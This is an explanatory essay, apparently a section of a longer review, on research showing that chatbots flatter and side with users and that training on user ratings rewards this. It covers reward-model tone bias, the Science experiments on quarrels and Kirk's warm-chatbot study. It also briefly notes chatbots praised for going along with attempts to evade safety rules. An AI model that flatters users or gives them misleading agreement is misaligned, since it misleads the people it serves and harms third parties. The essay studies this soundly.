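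Newer models tended to do better, but the correlation between release date and score was only 0.52. With just 16 models, the true correlation could be almost anywhere between 0 and 0.85. Some models did worse than the ones they replaced. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 31%, compared with 37% for GPT-5.1.

These scores depend heavily on the judge. DeepSeek R1, for example, got 39.5% from the trained reward model but 93.3% from Gemini 2.5 Flash. To check the reward model, five people compared 30 pairs of answers in each of three settings. In the setting where the model had rated one answer good and the other bad, they preferred the one it rated good 83% of the time. This is encouraging, but those pairs were probably among the easier ones, and the five people were not the users who asked the questions.

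The reward model may also have learned to score answers partly on their tone. When the researchers read answers that it had scored differently, they noticed that the first sentence often affected the score. "You are right. What I said earlier was inaccurate" scored higher than a more formal acknowledgement of the same mistake. Users may well prefer the first version, but it helps them no more than the second. A developer who trained a chatbot on these scores would need to watch for the problem OpenAI had when it trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up clicks.

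All the training data came from one Chinese assistant. The models ranked in a broadly similar order on three English benchmarks, but the same reward model also scored those.

AI models also seem to use the wrong methods to attract readers. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.17 million answers on the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. When asked to write more popular answers, AI models added evidence and step-by-step explanations, whereas the answers that people upvoted stood out more for emotion and memorable wording. This bears only indirectly on chatbots, since most voters on these sites are reading answers to somebody else's question. The finding also doesn't justify making chatbots more emotional, because an entertaining answer can be less useful.

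### How chatbots respond to complaints

In a sample of 2,000 user complaints to chatbots, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of the conversations ended as soon as the chatbot gave another poor reply. They then gave the 500 complaints in the benchmark to the 26 models and sorted the replies by strategy.

| Strategy | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Apologise | 46% |
| Agree with the user | 29% |
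| Explain the error | 15% |
| Use humour | 5% |
| Give the correction directly | 4% |
| Ask what was wrong | 2% |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced replies that the reward model rated as satisfactory for only 12.8% of the complaints. A user who asks how long a cover letter should be and complains that the answer is too long probably wants the reply "One page", without an apology first.

However, the categories seem to depend more on how a reply opens than on what it contains. One example of an apology reads, "Sorry, I was too verbose just now; here is the direct answer". That reply goes on to do what the user wanted, so the 4% figure understates how often chatbots corrected the problem. The success rate may also be low because the reward model was trained on people's clicks, and users who have just complained may rarely click "like", however good the next reply is.

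### Why feedback is hard to learn from

When users say what is wrong with an answer, developers should be able to train chatbots on those comments. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried this with conversations from the Arena site and from WildChat, which offered free access to GPT models in return for the logs. They counted rephrased requests and requests for more information as feedback, along with praise and corrections. By this broad definition, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

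Praise in the Arena conversations was a poor signal for training. The prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many came from users who were trying to get around the chatbot's safety rules and praised it for going along. A chatbot trained to repeat whatever earned praise would learn to go along with such attempts.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers using users' complaints about them, then trained two small models on the rewritten answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on answers that GPT-4o mini had written from scratch. Training on the rewritten answers gave better results in three of four tests on short questions, but worse results in all four tests on longer, more complex ones. The researchers suggest that a model learns from complaints to guess what users have left unsaid, which may make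 it follow detailed instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) think the AI judges that score such experiments are partly at fault. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they asked two models to improve answers that users had criticised, with and without showing them the criticism. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the criticism and 70% without it, and the smaller model 53% and 26%. Yet when only the version written with the criticism fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

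The evidence from real conversations is not very reliable, because another AI model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a person's (κ = 0.24). A second test is more reliable (κ = 0.81). The researchers added errors to good answers to maths and coding questions, and the judge chose the corrected answer 81% of the time for the smaller model but only 55% for the larger one. The judge seems to have trouble recognising improvements that a strong model could not have made without the user's help, which are the ones where feedback is most valuable.

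Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the feedback, so they have not shown that it would do better than Liu's. They found that only 48% of the feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe may then say it should be vegan. A chatbot should remember this for that user, but if it applied the preference to everyone, most people who asked for pasta would get the wrong recipe.

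### When users like conversations that may harm them

Users don't complain about a problem they haven't noticed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs of what they call disempowerment, where a conversation might distort users' view of reality, lead them to value judgements that are not really their own, or encourage them to act against their values. For instance, a user who hears only agreement about a quarrel might come away convinced that their partner is to blame.

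Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common in those about personal matters such as relationships. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, an Indian news report, reports signs of distorted beliefs in 1 in 1,300 conversations and of distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. These figures measure the potential for harm, since the researchers could see what people typed but not what happened to them afterward.

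Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't reliably give such replies low scores, and sometimes scored them above the alternatives. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that this may reveal a weakness in training chatbots on short-term preferences, but also that some people may simply want to hand over their decisions. People may also give more thumbs-ups in personal conversations whatever the advice. Still, the finding is a serious warning for developers, because these users were rating answers to their own questions in ordinary use, and training on their ratings would have rewarded the conversations most likely to mislead them.

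### What each signal measures

Each signal captures some of the four things a user can want (liking, task success, approval on reflection and later benefit) better than others.

| Signal | What it captures best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written wishes | Approval on reflection | People may not recognise an answer that meets them |
| Vibe-testing | Task success, and liking | Mostly technical users, and short tests |
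| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Liking | Very few people click |
| Complaint or correction | Task failure | Users have to notice the problem |
| Repeated or rephrased request | Task failure, less reliably | The user may just want something similar |
| Skimming | Lack of interest in the rest of the answer | The user may already have found what they needed |
| Long conversation or return visit | A mixture of liking, need and habit | Frustrated users may also keep going |

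What users write about the chatbot they want comes closest to what they would approve of on reflection, because they write it without a flattering answer in front of them. But most of PRISM's annotators wrote only a few sentences, so they may not have thought about it for long.

Observing which chatbot people use cannot replace asking them which one they prefer. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the chatbot that participants wrote to first or most often matched the one they said they preferred only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

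None of these signals directly measures whether a response helped the user later. An applicant may thank the chatbot for praising his two-page cover letter, send it off and never come back to say that he didn't get an interview.

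## When the better-liked chatbot serves people worse: experiments with users

Conversation logs can't show what happened to the applicant after he sent his letter, but experiments can get closer. Researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, ask how much they liked them, and measure an outcome, such as whether they intend to apologise to a friend. Because the assignment is random, the researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the chatbot. Most of the experiments in this section concern personal matters, where agreement is pleasant and the user may be wrong.

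### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often chatbots side with the user. It tested 11 models on three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, with replies that people had written. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as a plan to lie about having sent some documents.

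For the first and third sets, an AI judge labelled each reply according to whether it explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, explicitly disapproved, or did neither. The main measure was

endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + disapproving replies)

For the quarrels, the models simply had to say whether the user was in the wrong.

The paper's summary reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeated this as "49 percent more likely", while Lee (2026), in the Korean explainer *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, read it as 49 percentage points. The counts in the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), show that percentage points is correct. On the advice questions, people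 endorsed users' actions 39% of the time and the models averaged 87%, a gap of 48 points. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. A rate only 49% higher than people's would have been 58%.

The figure of 49 seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, the results for the three sets. The 48-point gap on advice questions is more meaningful, because only that set compares the models with replies that people wrote freely. On the quarrels, the human rate was 0% because the researchers had picked posts whose authors the community blamed. For the harmful acts, the paper's main text gives no human rate.

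Even that number excludes replies that neither endorsed nor disapproved, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice questions and 68% of the human ones. Counting every reply in the preprint's table, the models explicitly endorsed the user about 25% of the time, compared with 12% for people. They explicitly disapproved about 3% of the time, compared with 19% for people. The gap therefore comes at least as much from chatbots hardly ever telling users they are wrong as from chatbots endorsing them more often.

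The human replies were also top-voted Reddit comments and advice columns, which may be harsher than a friend's advice. In one of the paper's examples, the reply calls the person asking selfish and deluded.

The result for the quarrels is harder to interpret. The models cleared the user in 51% of cases, but random guessing would have cleared about 50%. To tell bias from poor judgement, we would also need to know how often the models blamed people whom the community had cleared. When the models could answer in their own words, they cleared the user slightly more often, in 56% of cases.

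### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which the Reddit community had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the community. In the third, people recalled a conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Both versions were polite, but the researchers had instructed one to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

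The table shows the estimated effect of getting the agreeable reply instead of the disapproving one, in points on a 1-to-7 scale. "Willingness to repair" averages the answers to three questions, about apologising, doing something to improve matters and changing one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of using it again |
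|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In all three experiments, participants gave higher ratings to the adviser that left them less willing to make up, and they trusted it more. The participants with imagined quarrels also wrote letters to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it is some evidence that the replies affected more than participants' questionnaire answers.

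People rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced them just as much. A warm, chatty tone made no clear difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise, so making a chatbot sound less gushing, as OpenAI has tried to do, may not change the effect of its advice. The content probably matters more. In the live chats, the agreeable chatbot asked the user to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies.

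The main weakness is that nobody got a neutral reply. The half-point difference in the live chats could mean that agreement made people less willing to apologise, that criticism made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues say they had trouble creating a neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as agreement. They did check that ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversations, sided with users about as often as the agreeable version. So the experiment compares a chatbot much like the ones people already used with one that always blames the user, which no company is likely to sell.

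PsyPost describes three experiments in which chatbots either validated or questioned people's political views, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. According to the article's headline, the sycophantic chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average.

More apologies are also not obviously better. In the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have a case. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and for them the agreeable chatbot was right. There is better reason to count apologies as a good outcome in the imagined quarrels, since a whole community thought the poster was at fault, but the participants had never met the person they imagined wronging. Neither design is ideal, though it is reassuring that both found effects in the same direction.

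*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response in Science, slightly overstates the findings when it says the experiments established a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave. Cheng and colleagues changed a chatbot's instructions, not its training, and apart from the letters, they measured what people intended to do. They did not test whether preference optimisation makes chatbots more agreeable, and the evidence on that from preference datasets and training experiments is more mixed.

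### A chatbot that argues back

Hall and Hart, in a paper published online in Computers in Human Behavior in October 2026, added the comparison that Cheng's experiments lacked. They asked 438 people to choose a relationship problem they cared about and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

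According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about the experiment, people liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thoughts in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on enjoyment and on how much people engaged with the problem.

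The result for the default chatbot suggests that if ordinary users' own chatbot began to challenge them, they would think harder about the problem and like the chatbot less, by roughly the difference found between the validating and challenging chatbots.

The outcome measures are fairly weak, however. People can feel they have learned something without having learned it, and an objection gives them more to write about whether or not it is any good. Lee points out that Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. They also studied only a single conversation on one type of problem. Someone who used the challenging chatbot for months might come to trust it more, or might stop using it.

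Hall and Hart ask in their title whether AI encourages lax thinking or whether people's liking for validation makes AI encourage it, and they lean towards the second answer. Their experiment shows that people like validation, but not that this liking produced the default chatbot. Support for that claim has to come from evidence about training, such as OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update.

Chatbots' advice can have serious consequences. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 44% of whom had used it for mental health or counselling. Of these, 18% reported making a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The survey doesn't show how many of those decisions were mistakes, or how many people had already made up their minds.

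### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

A rating after one conversation may not predict how someone will feel after twenty. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the chatbot did to build a relationship with the user, such as joking, expressing emotions or claiming to have had experiences of its own.

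They did this by changing the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a list of their own, *v*, that pushes these numbers towards relationship-seeking behaviour, and added some multiple of it while the model was writing:

new internal state = usual internal state + λ*v*

With λ at 0, the chatbot was the ordinary Llama 3.1. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at +1 it was at its friendliest. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their chatbot at 0.28, so commercial chatbots were typically already warmer than the ordinary Llama.

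The next table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0). Differences are in points out of 100.

| What participants reported | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

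After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold ones more. A developer who relied on first impressions would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold. People liked the moderately warm version best and were put off by the warmest.

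Meanwhile, people became sadder about their conversations ending, and their sadness grew slightly faster with the warmer chatbots. They also felt less understood as the weeks went by. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between liking and wanting, a pattern familiar from research on addiction, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

Participants varied a lot around the average. About 45% came to like and want their chatbot more, and 18% came to like and want it less. Another 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that giving people a warm chatbot instead of a cold one would produce one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people. For people who also used it to discuss personal matters, the estimate was one for every 11.

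Some of the growing sadness may have been a reaction to the study ending, though, since most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot.

After a month, users of the warm chatbots scored about the same as users of the cold ones on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing. The estimates are precise enough to make a large average effect unlikely, but they could easily miss serious harm to a few vulnerable people. The better-liked chatbot therefore served people no better, which is a milder result than Cheng's.

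### Where ratings and outcomes agree

Ratings did not always mislead in Kirk's experiment. People rated the warm and cold versions of the chatbot almost equally helpful, which fits the lack of any difference in wellbeing.

Ratings also diverged by subject when the researchers randomly assigned some participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and others to discuss British politics. Over the month, people found the emotional conversations slightly more likeable than the political ones (by 2.1 points) but less helpful (by 4.3 points), and those who had them ended up with marginally worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations). Helpfulness ratings therefore matched the health outcome better than likeability ratings did. The difference in health is tiny, and a comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that it reflects a lack of benefit from the emotional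 chats more than harm. Part of the gap between ratings and needs may come from the question that raters answer. Raters who are asked which response they prefer can reward charm, which they might do less if asked which one helped them more.

The coldest chatbot also did badly on measures other than ratings. People were in a better mood after talking to a warm chatbot than to a cold one, although this advantage also shrank over time. At the end of the study, participants could say goodbye, and 16% felt worse after saying it to the coldest version, compared with 2–3.5% for the others. Users of cold chatbots saw no improvement in wellbeing to make up for this. They did become less attached, which helps if the attachment would have led to dependency. But removing all warmth from a chatbot would probably make it less pleasant without making most people better off.

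Satisfaction and attachment can also rise together. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more among active users than in a comparison group, and satisfaction rose by 11 points more. This looks similar to what happened in the largest group in Kirk's experiment, whose members came to like and want the chatbot more. The results don't show whether the attachment was good for the active users.

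Outcomes are easier to measure when people use a chatbot for work. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, had 243 programmers work with seven models, which either completed their code or answered questions in a chat. Models that did better on automatic coding tests made the programmers more productive, though productivity did not rise in proportion to test scores. These models are now very old, so the exact results matter little. But the tests gave some indication of how much a model would help, even though they did not measure whether anyone enjoyed using it. For this kind of work, developers can therefore check ratings against more solid evidence, such as test results.

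Training can bring ratings and outcomes closer together too, as *RLHS* found when it collected ratings after people had seen simulated consequences.

### Who decides what counts as a good outcome

Researchers have to decide what is good for people before they can call one chatbot worse for them. Cheng and colleagues chose willingness to repair a relationship, Hall and Hart chose thinking hard about a problem, and Kirk and colleagues chose scores on health questionnaires. The participants chose none of them. Training chatbots to improve these measures even when users rate the results lower could be paternalistic, overriding people's choices for their own good.

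There is a good case for leaving the choice to users. A chatbot hears only one side of a quarrel and can't check it, while the user was there. Apologising is a mistake if the other person was to blame, and a chatbot that pressed people to apologise would do most harm to those who already blame themselves too easily. Ideas about when to apologise also differ between cultures, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their results probably reflect American norms. A company that trained one view into a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would have far more influence than any advice columnist.

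Enjoyment also has value. Someone who had twenty pleasant conversations and ended up no worse off has gained something, even if a questionnaire doesn't measure it. Lee adds that to a person who needs comfort after a hard day, a chatbot that starts with objections may seem accurate but cruel.

Users' own aims can justify overruling their ratings, even if experts know no better than they do how to live. People who ask whether they were wrong usually want to know the answer. In Cheng's live chats, 7% of participants with the agreeable chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% with the disapproving one. At least some people mistook automatic agreement for an impartial opinion. They had not knowingly chosen flattery, so an honest opinion would be closer to what they had asked for.

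Using a chatbot can also change what people want. In Kirk's experiment, a month with a warm chatbot made participants more interested in AI companionship, while a single conversation had no clear effect a month later. If a product creates some of its own demand, that demand is weaker evidence that the product is good for people.

Protecting the friend who never gets an apology isn't paternalism, because he is harmed by a chatbot that someone else chose to use.

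These arguments seem stronger to me for advice than for companionship. A person who asks for a judgement and gets automatic agreement hasn't received what they asked for, but a person who wants pleasant company and gets it has. Kirk's results give little reason to deny most adults such company, although they may justify a warning about attachment.

Neuroscience News suggests that AI models might be allowed, or even required, to tell users when they are in the wrong. A requirement would be hard to defend when the model has heard only one side. But a chatbot could mention how the other person might see the quarrel and say what it doesn't know, leaving the decision to the user. Lee proposes letting users choose how much a chatbot challenges them, with less agreement as the default in conversations about counselling or major decisions. Companies have to choose some default, and if Hall and Hart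 are right, the current one favours validation.

Researchers could also ask users what they think of a chatbot once those users know how it works. In the live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues collected ratings before telling participants whether they had talked to the agreeing or the disagreeing version. Asking for ratings again afterward would have shown how many people still preferred the agreeable chatbot once they knew it was set up to take their side.
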